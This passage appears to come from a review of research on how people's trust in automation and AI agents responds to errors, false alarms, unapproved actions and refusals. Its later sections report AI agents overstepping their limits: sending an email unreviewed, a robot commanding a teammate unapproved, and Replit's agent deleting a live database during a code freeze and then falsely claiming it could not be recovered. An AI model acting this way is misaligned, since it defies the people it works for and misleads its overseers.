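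To test the model, Guo and Yang used ratings from 39 people who had each worked through 100 trials with four simulated drones. They predicted each person's trust from the drones' successes and failures, the person's first 10 ratings and one further rating every 10 trials, and the other participants' data. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. Guo and Yang suggest that their model did better partly because it gives failures less weight as experience grows, whereas the older model subtracts the same amount for every fault. But they had limited the older model to the same information about successes and failures, so the comparison does not show how well that model works with all its original inputs.

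### What the tally leaves out

The model gives every failure the same weight. A drone that overlooks a dummy under thick trees adds as much to β as one that flies past a red jacket on open grass. The model also leaves out how the task turned out and whether the operator could have done it alone, although Yang and colleagues found that both affect trust. It doesn't include why the agent failed, either. If the agent falsely reports a gully as searched, the operator may start to doubt everything else it has reported, but the model would add wᶠ to β and leave all the earlier successes in α.

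The order of events does not affect the final prediction either. Ten successes followed by a failure produce the same α and β as a failure followed by ten successes, so the model cannot represent any lasting difference between early and late failures.

Guo and Yang list further limits. Their model assumes that the agent's ability stays constant and that the person learns immediately whether the agent succeeded, but an operator searching a hillside often does not find out right away. The data also came from sessions of about an hour, so they cannot show how trust changes over weeks of work.

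Many tasks can partly succeed. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model for a robot arm that carries tiles to a target. At every step, this version scores how closely the robot's movements match a person's demonstration and updates its estimate of trust. A constant sets how strongly trust depends on its own history. With a version like this, a drone that flew too high over a slope but still found the hiker could lose a little trust along the way. The scores still measure only how well the robot performs, so they would miss a false report.

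### Differences between people

Some people's trust does not follow the drones' record. Guo and Yang sorted their participants by how much they trusted the drones and how well the model predicted their ratings, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers", named after the statistical rule for updating beliefs, had trust that rose and fell roughly as the model predicted. The trust of "oscillators" swung far more than the drones' record could explain. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust whatever the drones did.

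Chung and Yang found the same three types among their 130 participants: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. Participants steered a marker on one screen while deciding whether to switch to another screen and look for threats. An automated detector warned them of threats but was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time.

The disbelievers followed the detector without checking on 18 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for the Bayesian group. Despite checking more, they did not score significantly better at finding threats, and they steered worse because they spent more time on the other screen. A disbeliever in the search might similarly replay so much footage that the team covers less ground and finds no more people.

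Before the experiment, Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics, and seven differed between the types. Disbelievers expected less benefit from automated systems and tended to be more prone to anxiety and other negative emotions. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood. Some of these differences may be accidental, since one or two of 28 comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

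The researchers also used the seven characteristics to predict which type a new person would be, and were right 70 per cent of the time. This was no more accurate than guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 participants were. Unlike that guess, the predictions picked out some of the rarer types.

These types are another reason to be wary of average losses in trust. When the agent misses the jacket, a disbeliever has little trust to lose, and an oscillator's rating might have dropped as far without the mistake.

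### The expectation of perfect machines

One common explanation for why failures damage trust is that people expect machines to be perfect, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema. A colleague's error is no great surprise because everyone knows that people make mistakes, but a machine's error would show someone who expected perfection that they had been wrong about the machine.

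*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people judge machines' errors more harshly than human errors. In its first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer, whose task was to use application details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for the next 10 students.

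Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. This cost them money, since people would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own forecasts. Three further studies found the same effect. In two of them, people predicted how many airline passengers left each US state, and their forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

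They also asked people to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The equivalent figures for people's confidence in their own forecasts were 2.70 and 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it in all four studies that made this comparison, while seeing the human's errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

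In that one exception, people chose between the model and the forecasts of an earlier participant. After they saw the forecasts, their confidence was 0.44 points lower in the model and 0.32 points lower in the other person. This suggests that people may be reluctant to lose confidence in themselves, and that this reluctance accounts for part of their apparent harshness towards machines. This matters for delegation because an operator who takes a slope back from the agent will often search it personally.

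Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 forecasts before they chose, so the studies don't isolate the effect of a single failure. The model also made sizeable errors. In the first study it misjudged a student's rank by about 23 places out of 100 on average, so it was reasonable for people to become less confident in a model that the researchers had described as sophisticated. Their mistake was to bet on a human forecaster who was even less accurate. Many did so even though they didn't think the human was better, as most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human.

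Trust may also matter more when operators delegate to machines than when they delegate to people. In a simulated industrial process, *The dynamics of trust* found that operators' trust in a partner was similarly related to how they allocated tasks for both humans and automation, but the link was weaker for humans. The same loss of trust might therefore lead operators to take more work away from a machine than from a person.

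Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, not avoiding algorithms in general. In the first study in Dietvorst and colleagues' paper, people who had not yet seen any forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out that others often cite that first paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms.

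Many people may also not expect machines to be perfect in the first place. Before using the threat detector, Chung and Yang's participants rated how strongly they expected automation to be almost perfectly reliable. The averages for the three types of participant ranged from 1.55 to 2.14 out of 5. The disbelievers had the lowest expectations, so disappointed hopes of perfection are unlikely to explain their distrust. These participants were mostly in their early twenties, and older operators, or people using a system with a better reputation, might expect more.

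In a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026; not the Guo of the Beta model) found that trust fell more after a human's mistake than after a robot's. Forty people assembled toy blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Half had a human teammate who was working with the researcher, and half had a robot with a human-like face. In the second of three rounds, the teammate left a block out of the instructions and then admitted the mistake. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each round.

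| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | Robot, before | Robot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.94 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.42 |
| Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 6.19 | 4.39 |
| Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 3.36 | 4.54 |
| Willingness to rely on the teammate | 6.10 | 4.35 | 4.71 | 4.34 |

In Guo's statistical model, overall trust fell by 1.29 points for the human and 0.34 for the robot, and the robot's fall was small enough that it might be due to chance. But belief in the teammate's competence fell by almost the same amount for both, 1.98 points for the human and 1.80 for the robot. The robot's overall score fell less mainly because participants thought it more benevolent after the mistake than before, and because they had not been very willing to rely on it in the first place. The higher benevolence rating may be due more to the robot's admission than to the mistake itself,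 since participants heard the admission before they filled in the questionnaire.

Guo attributes the result to people's initial expectations. They trusted the human more at first, so the human had more trust to lose, and after the mistake the two overall scores were nearly equal. The same explanation could account for much of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. In their first study, people began with more confidence in the model than in themselves, but after seeing its errors they were about equally confident in both.

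The Delft study is too small to be conclusive. Each group had only 20 people, all aged 18 to 27 and recruited through personal connections, and the researcher assigned them to a teammate partly by availability. Participants had also completed only one successful round before the mistake, so they had little first-hand evidence to weigh against it.

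## False alarms, missed events and obvious mistakes

An operator may lose a lot of trust or very little in a search agent that makes ten mistakes in a day, depending on the kind of mistakes. The agent can raise a false alarm by marking a rock as a person, or it can miss a person. Either mistake can happen on an image that anyone would find hard to read or on one the operator can read easily.

### The alarm threshold

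Suppose the agent scores each image by how much any shape in it looks like a person, and marks the image if the score passes a threshold. If its makers lower the threshold, the agent marks more of the images that show people, but also more of those that show rocks. If they raise it, the agent raises fewer false alarms but misses more people. To reduce both kinds of error, they need a detector with greater sensitivity, which is the ability to tell people from rocks.

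Makers of alarms usually choose a low threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, attribute this to a fail-safe approach in fields such as aviation and health care, where missing a critical event can be disastrous. With a low threshold, most alarms turn out to be false, especially when the event is rare.

For example, suppose 10 out of 1,000 images show a person. The agent marks 90 per cent of the images that show a person and 10 per cent of those that don't. That gives nine true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the alarms are real. This percentage is the alarm's positive predictive value. The table compares this setting with a higher threshold for an equally sensitive detector.

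| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a person that the agent marks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Empty images that the agent marks | 99 of 990 | 10 of 990 |
| Marked images that really show a person | 8% | 38% |
| Unmarked images that really are empty | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| All images judged correctly | 90% | 98.6% |

The overall success rate in the last row is a poor guide to which setting is better, because an agent that never marked anything would be right about 99 per cent of the images without finding anyone.

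With the low threshold, an operator who opens a dozen marked images has about a one in three chance of finding nothing but rocks. A few such runs may lead to what researchers call the "cry wolf" effect, where the operator opens marked images late or not at all, including the ones that show the hiker.

### Warnings and silence

The operator also learns something when the agent marks nothing. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for not acting while there is no alert. Because "reliance" more often covers both, it is clearer to say that operators respond to warnings or hold back when there are none.

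In principle, false alarms should make operators doubt the agent's warnings but not its silence. If the agent marks almost anything that might be a person, a slope it leaves unmarked is very probably empty. Misses should make operators doubt its silence, but if the agent marks only the clearest shapes, they have good reason to respond quickly when it does mark one.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people react this selectively. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and another had an aid that announced every failure and nothing else. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60 per cent of trials. One announced all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms,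 while the other missed 32 of them but gave no false alarms. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

False alarms slowed people's responses to warnings. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 for those whose aid missed failures. Even students with no aid were faster, at 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group still agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring them. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering, although they also accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms.

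Dixon and colleagues measured how much students trusted the aid's silence by tracking how well they controlled the joystick before any failure or alarm. A student who trusted the silence could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the target. Average tracking error was 182 in the group whose aid missed failures and 243 in the group whose aid gave false alarms, compared with 98 to 131 in the other two groups. The difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that misses reduced only people's trust in the aid's silence, while false alarms damaged both that trust and their response to alarms, and harmed performance more overall.

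The researchers suggest that false alarms do wider damage because people notice them at once, whereas they may not discover a miss until later, if at all. Someone annoyed by repeated false alarms may decide that the aid is bad without considering when each kind of error matters. The study did not collect trust ratings, so this explanation is a guess about attitudes based on behaviour.

The tracking result may also have a less psychological explanation. The aid that gave false alarms sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so students had reason to look at the gauge early because they could expect to need it within seconds. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the students who would have been looking ahead took longer to decide. On another measure, the false alarms did not visibly reduce students' confidence in the aid's silence. When the aid was correctly silent, the false-alarm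 group agreed with it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the group with the perfect aid.

Other experiments disagree about how far the effects of each type of error spread. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes as they flew simulated drones with aids that were 60 per cent reliable. Misses drew their attention away from searching the ground, and false alarms made them slower to look at the gauges after an alert, much as Meyer's distinction predicts. In some later work, misses also made people slightly less willing to respond to warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on warnings of conflicts between aircraft, found that performance suffered with systems prone to misses and improved with four false alarms for every miss.

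The effort needed to check each alarm probably explains part of this disagreement. If an operator can dismiss a marked rock in half a second, a hundred false alarms do less harm than one overlooked hiker. If each mark sends a ground party up a cliff path, the operator may reasonably want a higher threshold for marking.

### Telling operators what to expect

Operators may mind false alarms less if they know why the agent gives so many. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each person viewed 100 images at each of two system settings, and half the images contained a mine. The system was right about 83 images at each setting, but its errors differed between the two.

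| | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |

Before each set, the researchers told half the participants whether the false alarm rate was high or low, gave them a percentage, and explained that a higher rate meant the system might detect more mines. The other half were told nothing about the change. All participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each set.

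The informed group trusted the system more overall. Doubling the false alarms had no detectable effect on trust in either group, but the paper's conclusion describes a loss of trust among uninformed participants. The information did change how people responded to the images. At the high setting, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine themselves, as though there were more mines on the seabed, while informed participants kept nearly the same standard at both settings.

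This is almost the opposite of crying wolf, perhaps because a high share of the alarms were true. Half of the images contained a mine, so about 79 per cent of the alarms were real even at the high setting, compared with 56 per cent for the aid that gave false alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Participants also received no feedback during the main task. They were students with no experience of sonar, and Knocton and colleagues note that novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a real mine, in which case it would not lower their trust.

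The informed group's higher trust also does not show that they were better calibrated. They found mines no more accurately than the uninformed group, and people did no better with the system than on a later set of images without it.

### The 70 per cent threshold

Papers on trust often cite a rule that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than none. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who compared how well people performed with imperfect aids and without any. People did worse with an aid than alone when its reliability was below that threshold, and better when it was above.

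In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a more formal method and 12 studies. They put the crossover at 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent. Given that range, an aid could help people even if it is wrong more often than right, or harm them even if it is right 70 per cent of the time.

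The review did not compare how much people trusted the aids, but Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite the 70 per cent figure when arguing that automation must be extremely reliable to win high levels of trust and use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, give a range of 70 to 75 per cent and link it to errors and inefficiency, which is closer to what the review measured.

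People keep relying on an aid even when it harms their performance. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to sort out faulty products by judging the length of bars on a screen, with an aid that was right either 90 or 70 per cent of the time. They set the difficulty so that a typical student would be more accurate than the weaker aid but less accurate than the stronger one. Students relied too little on the stronger aid but still followed the weaker one, and telling them after each decision whether they had been right did not correct this. Those who trusted their aid more relied on it more, but their confidence in their own judgement made no difference.

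People in Yang and colleagues' picture-memory test still had moderate trust in an aid that was 70 per cent reliable, so trust ratings do not suddenly collapse at that level.

The threshold needs to be used with care, even as a guide to performance, because whether an aid helps depends on how well the operator does alone. An agent that finds 65 per cent of people could help a tired beginner but hold back an expert. Wickens and Dixon also included only studies in which people could see all the raw data themselves, whereas an operator who has sent a drone behind a ridge will see nothing until it returns.

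The percentage also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues calculated the reliability of Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before aircraft might come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or unnecessary alerts. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when the researchers counted all the occasions on which it correctly gave no alert, but below the whole interval when they left those occasions out. The low-threshold search agent shows the same problem. It classifies 90 per cent of all images correctly, but only nine out of 109, or 8 per cent, when the 891 empty images it correctly left unmarked are excluded.

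### Mistakes the operator would not have made

How foolish a mistake looks can affect trust, apart from the number of errors and whether they are false alarms or misses. In research cited by Zhang and colleagues, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid that missed either easy targets or difficult ones. After easy misses, people trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on difficult images, where they most needed help. In a second experiment, easy false alarms had a similar effect.

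One reason is that people are more likely to notice errors on easy tasks. An operator who sees a red jacket on open grass knows at once that the agent has missed it, but may never learn about a hiker under thick trees. People also judge ability by how difficult the task was. Suppose a good human searcher misses 1 per cent of people on open grass and 40 per cent under trees, while a poor one misses 20 and 70 per cent. If a searcher is equally likely to be good or poor, one miss under trees raises the probability that they are poor from 50 to 64 per cent, while one miss on open grass raises it to 95 per cent.

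This reasoning works for people because someone who fails at easy tasks will usually fail at hard ones too, but it can mislead when applied to AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, but it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard. Newer models would score far higher, but the finding that matters for trust is how people interpreted the failures.

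Participants estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve a hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and then estimated again. Their estimate fell further if it had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a hard one. From the paper's figures, the drop was about five percentage points larger after a failure on one of the easiest problems than after a failure on one of the hardest. For people judging another person's answers, the difference was about 11 points.

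In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether an odd mistake also makes people less willing to use an AI. They showed current and expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. All of the answers were useless, but some mistakes were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Of the parents who saw unreasonable mistakes, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw reasonable ones. Trust fell 75 per cent further among parents who saw unreasonable mistakes. Only 1.3 per cent of them later used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 per cent of the other group, but these figures represent roughly six and 15 people.

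*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found less effect on use. In it, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

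Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were only about one cent lower after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis found one exception. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them did fall further after failures on simple diagrams, so these mistakes seem to have affected what people thought of AI more than what they would pay to use the tool.

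The parents saw the chatbot's failures, while the bidders in the other experiment also saw between five and nine successes and could easily spot a pattern in the failures. Someone who has worked out that a tool fails only on simple diagrams can draw those by hand and still pay for help with the rest. Similarly, an operator who knows that the agent overlooks people in bright sunlight can keep it on the shaded slopes. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would reduce use more than errors on easy tasks, and propose testing this next.

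## Acting without permission and refusing to help

An agent that acts without permission can lose an operator's trust even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an operator is keeping drones off a ridge because a rescue helicopter is due, and asks the search agent to cover the north slope. The agent finishes early, flies on over the ridge and finds the hiker's rucksack. The rucksack is a real find and there was no collision, but the operator can no longer be sure that the agent will stay in the area it is given.

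### Surprises in the cockpit

Airline crews had this problem with automation decades before AI agents. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses "automation surprises" for situations in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or does not do something they expected. The paper draws on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

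A surprise usually starts with a misunderstanding that nobody notices. The flight system has several modes and can switch between them by itself, depending on what the pilots entered earlier, its internal logic and the conditions it senses. If the pilots miss a mode change, they will expect the system to do something other than what it is set up to do. The displays may show the change, but Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover it from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. That may leave them little time to recover.

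The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The flight over the ridge meets all three conditions if the operator didn't know that the agent starts new areas by itself and the screen gave no notice of it.

Most of these surprises had no serious consequences, but a few contributed to accidents. Pilots and airlines adapted, often by restricting which parts of the automation they used. Training managers remarked that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". Woods and Sarter showed people delegating less to a system that surprised them, but did not measure how people's trust in it changed.

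### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied the same kind of problem with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use it for five everyday tasks. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar tool. The tasks used invented files and a test email account.

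The students asked the agent to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and work out which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The table gives the average ratings for four of those questions.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
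|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. Students trusted the agent less on this task than on any other, and their wish to be asked was much stronger. The difference in trust was statistically significant against every other task except the schedule.

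High stakes alone did not have this effect. Pochampally and colleagues designed the submission check as the task with the most to lose, since a student could hand in the wrong version of graded work. Yet its ratings were close to those for finding a deadline. The agent only named a file, which the student could open before submitting, whereas an email reaches another person and nobody can take it back.

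Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it was done competently, but regrets that the agent acted without explicit approval. They distinguish this from an automation surprise, where the user doesn't understand what the machine did or why, and from a trust violation, by which they mean wrong or harmful output. Under a broader definition based on what the operator expected, the unreviewed email is also a trust violation, and it resembles an integrity violation more than a failure of skill.

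In written comments, all 20 students mentioned the lack of a confirmation step, and 18 wanted a preview. One said they had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it. This student did not consider the instruction to send the email as permission to send that particular text. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file to their folder. This seems closer to an automation surprise, since one of them complained mainly that the agent had not mentioned the file.

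The students' objection to the missing approval is hard to separate from their opinion of the email. They rated the email task as less successful than any other, so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. The student who had asked for the email to be sent but still wanted to review it was concerned about its content, saying they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. The study also did not ask students to rate their regret. Pochampally and colleagues inferred it from comments, but they had asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, so the comments show what students noticed more than how much they minded.

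The study used only one task of each kind, and the email differed from the submission check in several ways at once, including who would see the result. Pochampally and colleagues accept that they can't say which difference mattered. Each rating came from a single question, and all the students were from one university. The study also used a version of the agent that sends messages without asking, so a different agent might not have caused this reaction.

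Trust returned to 3.95 on the next task, comparing internships. Lee and See's functional specificity would explain this, because students could distrust the agent with email and still trust it to compare internships. But everyone did the tasks in the same order and no group skipped the email task, so trust in the later tasks might have been higher without it.

None of the students ruled out using the agent again, although nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. They agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use it in future with the right safeguards.

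### Leaving the agreed route

An experiment with a virtual robot gives clearer evidence that an unannounced action can lower trust by itself, because participants rated the robot before they knew the outcome. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, sent 82 people on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot that had to find the fastest safe route to the place where a helicopter would drop supplies. The participants followed the robot for protection and counted possible bombs along the way. They had seen the planned route on a map and walked it once in training, and they knew they had to keep to it because the helicopter pilot was expecting them.

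In the real mission, the robot turned off the route early. The river had dried up, which might allow a short cut, but the participants could not yet see the river. The robot said nothing to half of them and told the other half that it had detected a faster route because the river was dry. Later, some participants in each half received a message that they had arrived two minutes early, and the rest received a message that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

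The robot's turn lowered trust only when the robot didn't explain it. Immediately after the turn, trust was 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who had heard the explanation. The silent turn lowered ratings of both the robot's ability and its integrity, with a larger effect on ability. People apparently took an unexplained change of plan partly as a sign of poor navigation.

The outcome then mattered at least as much as whether the robot had explained itself. At the end, trust was 1.6 points higher among people whose mission had succeeded, and this effect was about the same with or without an explanation. A silent robot that succeeded earned roughly the same trust as one that explained itself and failed. So a good result can make up for much of the trust lost when a robot acts unannounced, at least when the operator learns of the result within minutes.

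The robot didn't ask for permission in either version, but an explanation was enough to keep trust steady. The students using OpenClaw, however, objected even though they knew exactly what the agent had done with their email. This may be because the robot explained itself as it turned, while the students found out about the email only after the agent had sent it. The participants on the mission also couldn't overrule the robot, so they had less reason to expect it to ask. Kox and colleagues recommend that in practice a robot should either ask before it departs from a plan or have an agreement in advance about when it may do so.

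### Taking control of another robot

*Put Words into Action*, a Delft master's thesis (Kroon, 2025), studied a robot that gave orders to a teammate without its leader's approval. Thirty people each led a simulated search and rescue team with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot followed instructions. At first, RescueBot asked the leader whenever it wanted HelperBot's assistance. After about four minutes, roughly a third of the way through the mission, it summoned HelperBot without asking, to clear an obstacle or carry a victim. Kroon chose an action that served the mission so that the leader could object only to losing control.

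RescueBot then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also handed back authority by recommending actions instead of announcing them, and the leader got a button that could stop it from calling on HelperBot. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire two minutes into the mission, just after the unapproved order, and at the end.

| Average trust score | Before the order | Just after it | At the end |
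|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and authority handed back | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Handing back authority did not restore trust. Scores kept falling in both groups after the promise. They fell further in the group that got its authority back, but that difference could be due to chance. Six of the 15 people who had the button never pressed it.

Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of what RescueBot had done, or given them one more thing to manage. The second explanation fits poorly with another result, because among people with the button, those who reported a heavier task load tended to regain more trust, or lose less, than those who reported a lighter one.

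It is also unclear how much of the fall in trust the unapproved order caused. Every participant experienced it, so there was no comparison group. The simulation also slowed as it ran, from about a tenth of a second per step to over a second, and several participants complained about slow robots. Some leaders felt betrayed by the order, but others liked RescueBot's assertiveness, and one said afterwards that the robots had acted entirely on the leader's decisions. An overloaded operator may welcome an agent that takes over some decisions, or may not notice that it has.

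### The deleted database

In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes code from users' descriptions. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted, without permission, a live database containing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and after eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr did get it back.

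SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin wrote in posts quoted by The Stack that every tool has flaws, but asked "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production" if it ignored all orders. He was complaining more about disobedience than lack of skill. But he had also lost data and received a false report, so his complaint doesn't show how much the broken freeze would have mattered by itself.

According to SaaStr, the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Replit offered no way to enforce it. SaaStr also had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a database. Replit responded by separating the test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. SaaStr advised other companies to give agents minimal permissions at first, extend them as the agents prove reliable, and keep using traditional methods for critical systems. Companies that followed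 this advice would still use agents but delegate less to them.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and its database when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrongly treated them as duplicates and deleted them (Fortune, 2026). A setup error on a new laptop caused the mistake. Grigorev had let the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish, and he blamed that decision, writing afterwards that he had "over-relied" on it. Lemkin, who had told his agent to stop, blamed the agent. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that an operator's prior instructions affect whether they see similar damage as a broken rule or as their own misjudgement.

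### Robots that do not come when called

An operator can also lose trust in an agent that does too little. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues, 2024), 22 people, most of them visitors to an arts venue in Bristol, checked a building for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. Participants scanned codes on the walls with a tablet. Half of the codes also needed a robot, which participants called by pressing a button. Two experimenters drove the robots, which seemed to be autonomous.

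For half the participants, the robots stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, then showed "Robot is unavailable" in response to every call, while the robots continued their rounds. At the end, these participants trusted the robots less than those whose robots had always responded. Their ratings of the robots' integrity and of whether the robots acted as part of the team also worsened relative to the other group's.

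Many participants did not settle on a technical fault as the reason for the robots' silence, even though the tablet had suggested one. Some thought that the robots must be doing something more important. One called them selfish and said that a human's request should take priority. Another first assumed a signal problem or a robot busy with another task, but began to suspect "an integrity issue" after the silence had happened three or four times. The type of violation people perceive can therefore change with repetition, from a lack of ability to a lack of commitment.

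The change in behaviour is harder to interpret. People whose robots stopped responding sent them about 35 messages on average, compared with 12 in the other group, and scanned slightly more codes alone (6.4 compared with 5.3). But someone whose robot doesn't come will naturally call again or do something else in the meantime, whatever they think of it. Once the robots were responding again, most people seem to have gone back for the codes they had left. They had lost trust in the robots but still needed one for the task, and over the whole session they completed nearly as many joint scans as the other group (4.4 compared with 4.9).

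A robot that refuses to help for a good reason can lose people's trust just as sharply. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was guiding someone out of the building, where the player could not see it. It told half the players only "I'm busy", and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. Either way, it was available again after 30 seconds.

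| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Hearing the reason for the refusal did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but by the end of the game, players who had heard it trusted the robot almost as much as before. Those who had not heard it had regained only about half of the trust they lost. Webb and colleagues suggest that players first reacted emotionally to the refusal and only later took the reason into account.

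On the military mission, by contrast, an explanation entirely prevented the loss of trust. The people following the robot to the supply drop lost nothing when it turned, whereas the players were standing in front of a fire they could not put out. The players also had to take the robot's word that someone else needed help more.

A longer questionnaire that the players filled in before and after the game shows less benefit from giving a reason. Scores dropped by 6.4 points in the group that heard "I'm busy" and by 5.8 in the other group. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size. The game can't show whether the refusal made people delegate less, because players could not finish it without the robot.

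### How often to ask

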